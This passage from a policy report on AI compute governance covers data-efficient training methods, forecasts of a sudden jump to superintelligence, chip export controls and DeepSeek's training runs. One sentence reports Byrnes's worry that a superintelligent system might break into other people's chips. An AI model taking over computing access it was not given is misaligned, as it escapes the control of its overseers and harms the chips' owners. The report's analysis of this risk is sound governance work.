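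The comparison favours the ensemble, however. Using smaller batches, which means updating the parameters after fewer examples, raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. The model trained on the full text used the original settings and might also have improved with smaller batches. All these models also started with what Llama had learned in a much larger training run.

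### The Slowrun contest

The research group Q Labs runs *NanoGPT Slowrun*, an open contest for this kind of training. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute and time, and the model with the lowest error on unseen text wins. The name plays on "speedruns", contests to train a model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware with unlimited text.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes Q Labs' own method for the contest. The researchers build an ensemble from many copies of a model saved during the same training run, instead of having to train every member from scratch. Every two passes, they raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to push the model away from its current solution, then lower it until the model settles and save a copy. Each later copy also learns to imitate the predictions of the copy before it, which makes it better. The researchers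 use a small amount of held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

q0 used 1.8 billion parameters and 960 total passes over its text, and it did as well as the contest's reference method would with 12.9 times as much text. The formula gives 10^21 FLOP for the run, or a month on one H100. The true amount is higher because some layers process each token five times and the imitation step adds computation.

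The resulting model is still very weak. It answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, and 81 per cent on SciQ, another science test. It was trained on 100 million tokens, and the reference method would need about 1.3 billion to do as well. V4-Pro was trained on about 26,000 times the larger number.

The number of passes fell quickly, which is the more interesting result for compute governance. A strong conventional ensemble needed 256 passes for a tenfold saving in data, while q0 reached the same error with about 56. If the reference model has the same number of parameters and reads its text once, the ratio e / s falls from about 26 to about 6. q0 still takes more compute than ordinary training on ten times the text, but far less than the conventional ensemble.

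According to a study by Muennighoff and colleagues that Mandal and colleagues cite, repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes, so a developer can use roughly a quarter of the text with about the same amount of compute. Mandal and colleagues also found a small gain that needs no extra training. They saved four copies of the model near the end of a single pass and combined them, which reduced the error from 3.802 to 3.765, though three more passes of ordinary training reduced it about twelve times as much.

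### Companies that promise more

Investors are funding attempts at much larger improvements than these. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the San Francisco start-up raised $1 billion in October, nine months after a first round of $180 million. The company wants to train models with less data and compute. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The company's founders think closing this gap may require replacing gradient descent, the step-by-step correction of parameters that developers use to train nearly all models today.

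Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation, which wants to train models on 100 times less data and has sought up to $1 billion in funding. In May, Flourish, led by Thomas Reardon, who helped create Internet Explorer, was reportedly raising about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy.

These figures are hopes, and Flapping Airplanes has no product yet. Some of its current work is more conventional. It is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and co-founder Asher Spector told Bloomberg that even 10 per cent more performance from each chip would be very valuable. A gain of that size would barely change a safety margin, whereas a hundredfold saving in data could change it a great deal, but only if the new method did not offset the saving with extra passes over the data or larger models. The company plans to sell its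 technology to other AI companies, so a successful method might not stay in one laboratory for long.

### Three possible effects on visibility

Suppose a general model now takes 10^25 FLOP to train, or 2,900 H100s running for a hundred days. The table shows how three kinds of data saving would change that training run. The last row covers a case where 1 per cent of the compute goes into teaching the model a specialised skill, and only that part needs less compute.

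| What the new method saves | Example | Training compute | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, at the cost of more compute | A twelfth of the text, 256 passes | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 62,000 |
| Both data and compute | A hundredth of the text, 10 passes | 10^24 FLOP | 290 |
| Data for one specialised skill | 17.5 times less specialised text, read once | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,900 |

The published experiments mostly support the possibility that developers save data by using more compute. A run with 62,000 chips would draw about 93 megawatts, which should be easy to detect in a satellite survey. But the safety margin depends on the working method that needs the least compute, and a developer with enough text can keep using methods that need less compute than the data-saving ones. The data-saving methods therefore don't change the margin for most capabilities. They matter more for restricted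 biological data, because an actor could use extra compute to make up for missing measurements.

A method that saved both data and compute would be much worse for visibility, since a survey would miss 290 chips. The human brain is still the strongest evidence that such a method is possible, and no published experiment comes close to it. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes such a method, which would train an extremely large network at a very high learning rate on a small, varied dataset. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely", and testing it would take a model with several trillion parameters. At two trillion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the test alone would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

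Some evidence, such as the mathematics experiment and the grammar tests in BabyLM, also suggests savings in narrow tasks. Gwern notes that neural networks already seem to learn about as well as people in several like-for-like comparisons, including one in which a model learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a grammar book. Such savings hardly change the size of a general training run. Someone who starts from an open-weight model needs to do only the specialised training, which in the example would take 2 chips instead of 29, but a satellite survey would miss either number of chips.

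A method that first works on a narrow task may later work on others. Forethought points out that learning methods carry over to new subjects much better than trained networks do. For example, a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same method can train a network for either game. Forethought also treats software progress as getting the same capability from less compute and less data. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and Q Labs, the data needed fell but the compute rose. Both would fall if a later method achieved q0's tenfold data saving with fewer than ten passes and no larger a model.

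## The predicted discovery of a far more efficient learning method

Some writers on AI predict that researchers will find a learning method that needs a thousandth of today's training compute or less. They expect the discovery to take effect quickly because the chips it would need are already in use. If they are right, a safety margin that looks wide enough for several years could disappear within months.

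### Two versions of the prediction

The blogger lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, made five claims:

1. Today's neural networks learn so inefficiently from data that they will never beat people at everything, however large they get. Robotics is an exception, because machinery is the limit there.
2. The brain uses a radically different learning algorithm that gains much more from additional data.
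3. A handful of scientific papers could describe that algorithm, and they would be about as long and complex as Einstein's papers of 1905.
4. Once the mathematics is public, the algorithm will be running at scale on silicon chips in less than ten years.
5. Within another ten years, a start-up will be able to afford to run it at a level beyond the smartest person alive.

lsusr deliberately left out some technical insights, so readers cannot check all of the reasoning. When a reader asked how likely the claims were, lsusr answered "at least 10%". Another reader thought each of the first three claims more likely than not, but gave the fourth far less than 5 per cent, because a neuron has at least a thousand connections and a transistor perhaps ten. Carlsmith's estimate is a better guide, because it compares the work that brains and computers do instead of the number of their parts. At his central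 figure, one H100 is about as fast as a brain.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts "foom", slang for a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. A superintelligence would work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Byrnes believes that language models will never reach that level, and that somebody will find a brain-like method that does, probably in 5 to 25 years. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.

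These two guesses are slightly inconsistent. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 card would take 19 years to perform at 40 per cent of its peak. To finish within a year, the card would need a method that takes only about 10^21 FLOP. But Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which could perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP in two months. At Colossus 2's average cost of $32,500 per H100-equivalent, ten would cost $325,000.

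Byrnes concludes that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence. He writes that it would be "only marginally helpful" for a government to know where every giant data centre is and what code it is running.

He also expects superintelligence to follow very soon after the first impressive results. He guesses that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years. Language models become useful early by imitating human text, he argues, while a brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get it far beyond that level.

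lsusr's timetable is much slower. If it takes nearly ten years to get from published mathematics to a system running at scale, governments have time to respond after the discovery. On Byrnes's timetable, they would need to have their measures ready beforehand.

### From inefficiency to a sudden jump

Readers of lsusr's post objected to the title because people had been calling this situation a hardware overhang for more than ten years, and lsusr agreed. Both terms are useful if they keep separate meanings. There is an algorithmic overhang if much better learning methods are possible but undiscovered. In that case, the world's data centres already contain a very large hardware overhang, because current methods get far less out of the chips than better ones could.

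The argument for a sudden jump starts from how much more data today's models need than people do, which suggests that much better methods are possible. The chips to run those methods already exist, so nobody would have to build anything after the discovery. If the method cuts the compute needed by a larger factor than an actor's safety margin, the margin is gone as soon as the actor learns it.

Colossus 2 shows how large the overhang could be. At 40 per cent of their peak, its 1.1 million H100-equivalents could run about 440,000 human-level systems at human speed by Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, or 4.4 million by the lower figure that Byrnes prefers. Ten H100s could run 4 systems by Carlsmith's estimate, or 40 by Byrnes's. A small group could therefore train such a system in secret but would need a large site to run many copies, so knowing where the large sites are would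 still help. Byrnes worries that the system might break into other people's chips, in which case security at those sites would matter more than a list of them.

Comments on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) question the argument's starting point. One commenter notes that people's existing knowledge of the world helps them even on tests meant to measure how quickly someone learns an abstract problem, so people may look like faster learners than they are. Another expects that whatever makes human learning efficient will require more compute of some form. Most methods from the BabyLM and Slowrun contests fit that expectation because they save data by using extra compute.

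A larger gap in the argument is between showing that a better learning method is possible and showing that somebody will find it. The brain is evidence that such a method exists, but researchers could still discover it in many small steps over decades.

### How much room is left

Forethought estimates that better software could make AI training about 10^12 times more efficient before it reaches physical limits. If GPT-6 exceeds GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, training it takes 10^29 FLOP, which is 10^5 times the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in thirty years. Better data and algorithms might also be 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than human learning. Multiplying these two factors gives a range of 10^9 to 10^15, with 10^12 in the middle.

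The first part depends on a training run that nobody could have carried out, because Colossus 2 would need about seven years to perform 10^29 FLOP. If the comparison instead starts from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the range falls to between 10^7 and 10^13.

The second part is weaker still. Tom Davidson, one of the two researchers who produced it, says he interviewed people about possible improvements beyond the brain and asked them to guess the size of each. He calls the result especially speculative. Taken literally, a 10^12-fold improvement would let one H100 match the 10^29 FLOP training run in about four minutes, and no experiment has shown an improvement close to that size.

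But a much smaller improvement would be enough to defeat monitoring, because a hundredfold gain would remove a hundredfold safety margin. Whether software suddenly improves a hundredfold therefore matters much more than whether it could improve by ten or twelve orders of magnitude.

### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that if such a method existed, somebody should have found it already, or at least found a partial version good enough to sell. AI companies spend billions of dollars on research, and a method that saved most of their training costs would be worth a fortune.

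Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely make sudden jumps that could have happened years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak precedents, because nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them. His comparison with nuclear chain reactions is better. Nobody could produce one until physicists understood the nucleus, and a jump in AI may also require an insight that money can't buy directly. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unproven despite a $1 million prize, although the proof may turn out to be short.

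A comment on his post gives another reason why researchers might have missed such a method. In 2025, performing 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the commenter takes as roughly a human lifetime of computation, cost about $200,000, and the cost should fall to around $30,000 within five years. Until recently, few researchers could afford even one experiment on that scale. If the method shows its value only at that scale, their failure to find it so far is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. However, as experiments get cheaper, more people will try them, which makes it more likely that several groups will find parts of the method at different times.

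### What earlier discoveries cost

If discovering better methods took enormous computing power, governments could expect the discoveries to come from a few large companies. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much computing power it took to develop 36 innovations in pre-training. He took the innovations from the technical reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were built on. For each one, he added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

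| Innovation | What it does | Compute in the original paper | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 6 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Relates all the tokens in a passage directly | 4 × 10^19 | 28 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up that step on the chip | 6 × 10^20 | 18 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against the amount of text | 1.05 × 10^23 | 8 years |
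| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | 31 years |

Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute, because they were mostly faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed no full training run. But researchers often needed many chips to test them. Testing one method for splitting a model across chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

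Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a legal cap on compute would have prevented. Capping total compute at the level of GPT-2's training run, or hardware at eight H100s, would have prevented only about half. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The most compute-intensive innovation in his list used less than 10^24 FLOP, so a cap at that level would have allowed all 36.

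These results support one of Byrnes's claims, that a small group can discover something important. The researchers who invented the transformer trained their models on a single machine with eight chips that were far slower than H100s. But recent innovations have used much more compute. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the total compute used rose 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware rose 2.1-fold, both faster than the 1.3-fold annual improvement in compute per dollar. If these trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. The growth may mean that ideas needing little compute are running out, or just that researchers use more chips when they have them.

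Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the actual research used more computing power. But researchers under a cap could use it more economically, and might look for methods suited to small runs. The study also covers only improvements that worked well enough for Meta or DeepSeek to adopt, so it can't show how much computing power it would take to find a method unlike any of them.

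The transformer is the nearest precedent for the predicted discovery. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an extrapolation that the transformer was already about 91 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of the first transformer experiments. But GPT-4 came nearly six years later, partly because companies had to raise money and build data centres. If a gain of that size came today, the data centres would already exist.

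### What would make the gain gradual

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes's post that researchers will have a poor version of a new method before they have a good one. If the first useful version needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, and a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, training would take 10^27 FLOP. That would require 290,000 H100s running for a hundred days, slightly more than Colossus 1 had in 2025. In that case, a large company would use the method first, at a site that satellites can see. The method would then take another 2.5 years to match the brain's efficiency if the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, or 6.3 years if it fell threefold a year.

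Greenblatt expects developers to combine early versions of the new method with language models, which would blend it into existing trends. He also doubts that machines go quickly from human level to far beyond it. He estimates from AlphaZero's record at Go that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires some ingredient that is slow to improve, and he can't think of one that would hold back a brain-like system for long. Once researchers broadly understood how the brain learns, they could find the remaining details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He also doubts that imitation would help, since a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard would probably learn less than one who asked what it meant.

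Other readers disagreed about whether evolution implies gradual progress. One argument was that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's method should consist of parts that help on their own, and researchers who find a few of them should get a moderately good system. The counterargument was that somebody who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Progress should be gradual if researchers keep whatever improves their results, but success could come all at once if they copy the brain without understanding it.

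Byrnes looks for support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning method have made training perhaps 10 times more efficient since 2018. One of his examples is nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

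600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data)

He infers that researchers soon get close to the best a given approach allows, so a new approach would also mature quickly. He calls this weak evidence, and his split is a guess. Even these gains took seven years, although a method that trains in days on a few chips would allow much faster experiments.

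Some methods help more in larger training runs. Forethought estimates that new methods improved training efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for runs that grew as they actually did, but only 155-fold for a run held at 10^18 FLOP. Methods like these become easier to notice as runs get larger. If nobody had invented the transformer by now, even a badly made one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers could hardly overlook it. As data centres grow, such discoveries therefore become more likely, and large companies should make them first. But Byrnes predicts a method that already works well on a few chips, and large companies would not have this advantage in finding it.

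### Whether a pause stores up progress

Some critics of a pause in AI development use the idea of a hardware overhang differently. They argue that chips would keep improving during the pause, and that developers would quickly make up the lost progress when it ended. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this would happen only if the restriction ended suddenly or developers found a way around it, and if they could then catch up with where they would have been.

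The size of the possible rush after a pause depends on what companies do during it. If the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, and companies keep buying the chips for that growth during a two-year pause, they could start a run 16 times larger when it ends. If their budgets stay fixed and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the run could be only twice as large.

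AI Impacts expects developers to catch up only partly after a pause, because they learn from each training run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Companies would also lose revenue, investors and staff during a pause, and they would have no new AI models to help with research.

A researcher at the same organisation searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a precedent, meaning a steady trend that stopped for some outside reason and then caught up quickly because an important input had improved. The graphs came from a database of 135 entries on costs and production and from 21 case studies.

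The nearest example was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and made no major progress until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft, and the record rose very quickly for two years, but it stalled again before it had quite returned to the old trend. Few people put much money into land speed records, so a richer industry might have fitted a jet engine to a car much sooner.

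Optical cables looked more like the predicted pattern, because progress paused and then caught up with the trend. But no outside event had caused the pause, so the case is not a precedent for lifting a ban. Engineers needed three changes to work at the same time before they could move from the third generation of cables to the fourth. This shows that a technology can jump when several improvements depend on one another, and Byrnes's critics would have to allow that a brain-like method could do the same.

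The researcher concluded that pauses rarely cause overhangs, and suggested some reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, scientists halted some genetic engineering experiments, and a year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Investors and students also lose interest in a banned field. And AI companies buy so many AI chips that a pause would probably slow chip improvement too.

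One reader proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States had seven fleet aircraft carriers at the start of the Second World War and added 27 during it. Another reader replied that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The researcher found the available data on naval tonnage too unreliable to settle the question.

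The search is stronger evidence against a confident prediction of catch-up growth than against the possibility of it, because pauses that have an outside cause and end completely are so rare that hardly any of the graphs could have shown what happens after one.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't test the prediction either. The company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that in August it interrupted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 5 per cent in two weeks, far less than the error in outsiders' estimates of any training run. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, but its competitors did not have to stop, and research on new methods could continue. A test would need a long, industry-wide pause that ended suddenly.

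### Early signs

If the gain is gradual, it should show up in public measurements before small groups can use it. For example, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted results it had held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of faster progress, caused by reasoning models. But Epoch AI published this in April 2026, about 19 months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model. On Byrnes's timetable, a delay that long could use up most of the warning time.

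A more direct sign would be the ratio of the compute a new method needs to the compute an ordinary method needs for the same performance on a broad range of tasks. For the Slowrun method q0 this ratio is about 6, so it still takes more compute than training on extra text. A ratio of one hundredth at several model sizes would be strong evidence of a new kind of method. If the ratio fell gradually over several years, and first in large runs, Greenblatt would be right about the pace. If an obscure method reached one hundredth within a few months on a handful of chips, that would support Byrnes's view.

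Byrnes expects the method to look like a minor research field until shortly before superintelligence, with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, perhaps in robotics. Its developers would be under little pressure to sell anything, because they would not need investors to pay for chips. The absence of visible progress is therefore only weak evidence against his prediction. Governments could ask companies that have raised money publicly to look for new methods, such as Flapping Airplanes, to measure and report this ratio, but they would not know which researchers with ten H100s to ask.

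## DeepSeek and the limits of export controls

DeepSeek is much easier to watch than an unknown group with ten H100s. It publishes its models' weights and long technical reports, and the US government had been restricting chip sales to China for more than two years when the company became famous. Its training runs show how much a government can do about a known developer in a rival country.

### US chip controls since October 2022

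The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100 in the arithmetic used for training but exchanged data less than half as fast. A year later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls so that the H800 also needed a licence. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed.

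In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. A month later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports to most of the world, but the US never enforced it.

Since then the government has loosened and tightened the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China. According to the text in the Federal Register, a seller may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government also takes 25 per cent of such sales, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*.

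When the offer came, China had already ordered a security review of the H20 and asked its AI companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, and it did not simply accept. By November 2026, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* described Nvidia as having lost access to China's domestic market.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 A100s, Nvidia's generation before the H100. In December 2024 it published V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters and a training text of 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

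C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million, the figure that made the company famous. The reported chip-hours are plausible because they imply that each chip ran at about a third of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which is normal for a large run.

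DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only chip rental for the final run, not salaries or earlier research and experiments. Buying the hardware would have cost far more than renting it for two months. At Colossus 2's average cost of $32,500 per H100-equivalent, a site with 2,048 chips would cost about $67 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including slower versions, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

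R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with additional reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that this stage took about 147,000 H800 chip-hours, worth $294,000. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

The size of V3's training run should not have surprised anyone, although investors were surprised. DeepSeek had publicly described its A100 cluster, and 10,000 A100s running at 40 per cent of their peak perform about 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, three times what V3 took. Outsiders did not know that the run was under way, which chips it used or how good the model would be until they read DeepSeek's report and tested the model. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the run drew about 3 megawatts, less than a third of the power a site must draw for a satellite survey to find it reliably. The run's compute was also well below the EU and US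 thresholds.

### The V4 models and the chips behind them

DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April 2026. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about a quarter of V4-Pro's total.

This time outsiders had some warning. In February a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The official offered no public evidence. DeepSeek had also let Chinese but not American chipmakers test V4 early. The models' size and the amount of training text became public only when DeepSeek published its report.

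Technical evidence about the chips came more than six months after the release, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training starts, a program fills a model's parameters with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed. Where each number ends up depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Some parameters hardly change during training, so DePue could search trillions of combinations of seeds and chip layouts for one that reproduced those parameters.

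V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched one with 152. The method's results agreed with the developers' disclosures for all 24 models whose hardware had been disclosed. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* adds that a real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of V4-Flash's parameters that DePue selected for the test, and that an H100 failed to reproduce them.

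This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4-Flash's starting values on a Blackwell chip. It does not prove that the company did the rest of the training on such chips, and it does not show where the chips were or whether anybody broke the law. As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the published data did not include V4-Pro. DePue estimates that V4-Pro's run needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, within a wider range of 750 to 6,000. Even at 2 kilowatts each, 2,500 chips would draw only 5 megawatts, so a satellite survey could easily have missed this run too. The method works only on published weights, so DeepSeek could have avoided it by keeping the weights private.

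### Did the controls work?

The controls hindered DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. V4-Pro took about three times as much training compute as V3 had 16 months earlier. Matching the fourfold annual growth of the largest runs would have required more than a sixfold increase. According to the company's report on V4, the model's reasoning ability is 3 to 6 months behind that of the best closed models. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, because DeepSeek also had less money than its American competitors and may have preferred smaller runs.

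DeepSeek's engineers also adapted to the H800's slow connections by limiting how many servers each token's data could travel to and doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with an input of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed and 10 per cent of the memory for storing the earlier text. V4 also drops the limit on servers. Better-connected chips would make that easier, although the paper describes a redesign of how the work is divided between chips.

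Switching to domestic chips is another way to adapt, though a slower one. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to Singh, while other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose documents confirmed training on Ascend chips. The press had widely reported that DeepSeek used them too, but DeepSeek's documents did not say so. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the V4 models on Ascend hardware, which is a much smaller job than training a model from scratch.

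People with opposite commercial interests read this record differently. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs, and that the controls mattered more than ever. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would benefit the United States. The disagreement is about what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. If it had pursued the same savings anyway, the controls only limited its computing power. If scarcity drove the research, the controls helped produce methods that anyone can now use, because DeepSeek publishes them.

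Amodei's reading seems more likely, because a method that saves compute is valuable to every developer, including those with plenty of chips. But V3 is weak evidence about the tighter rules of 2023, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 until then. Controls on sales also take years to take full effect, since companies keep the chips they already own. The controls limit how many large models Chinese companies can train and run, but they did not keep DeepSeek below any particular level of capability for long.

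### Smuggling allegations and rented chips

US officials have worried for years about chips reaching China through third countries. Their best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

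The inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, only on 23 November 2026. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department listed six other firms at the same time, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the listing will hardly affect Megaspeed because the department left out a designation that covers foreign-made chips. Tom's Hardware replies that another rule already covers those chips worldwide.

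A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad, which was apparently legal until November, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Singh cites an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Since 19 November, a rule has required a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at about 750 H100s. That many chips could finish a training run the size of V4-Flash's in about 100 days, but would need a year for one the size of V4-Pro's. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's effects won't be known before 2027.

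Export controls can also make chips harder to track. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may have no formal records, so investigators cannot trace them through sales and payments. DeepSeek could openly report its H800s in 2024, but a company using chips that need an American licence has good reason not to name them.

### Four sources of leverage

If the US government had learned of the V3 training run on its first day, it would have had 57 days to act against a Chinese company using its own chips in its own country. An American court could not have ordered the company to stop, and a ban on new sales would not have affected chips the company already had. A state that wants to change a training run needs legal authority over the developer, control of something the developer must keep buying, an offer the developer will accept, or a threat the developer believes.

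| Leverage | Over the state's own companies | Over an ally's | Over a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Strong | Mostly through the ally's government | Almost none |
| Control of supplies | Strong | Strong if they depend on its chips | Partial, and weaker as the rival builds its own |
| A bargain | Available, but rarely necessary | Usually available | Available if both sides gain |
| Threat | Legal penalties | Would damage the alliance | Possible, but dangerous |

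Only jurisdiction reliably lets a state stop a particular training run. A regulator can order a company within its jurisdiction to switch off its computers and fine it if it refuses. To stop a run abroad, a state has to rely on another government to use its own jurisdiction. Malaysia, for example, will tell its data centres not to host or serve the seven firms that the US blacklisted, according to NextShark.

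Controlling supplies reaches further but works slowly. The United States can stop Nvidia from selling to China, and with Dutch help it can keep China from buying the machines that make the most advanced chips. But each refusal gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. Renting out chips gives more leverage than selling them, because the data centre's owner can end the rental at any time.

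A bargain can cover things that law and trade controls cannot, but each side has to give something up. In November 2025, during a trade truce, the US suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). China can also withhold supplies such as rare earths, gallium and germanium. It threatened countermeasures after the rule on rented chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A government that uses chip controls to win trade concessions may therefore have to relax them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. An agreement to limit training would be harder, because each side would need to check that the other was keeping it.

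### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for using threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this already roughly describes the situation between the great powers, because a state could hardly ignore a rival that was about to gain such an advantage.

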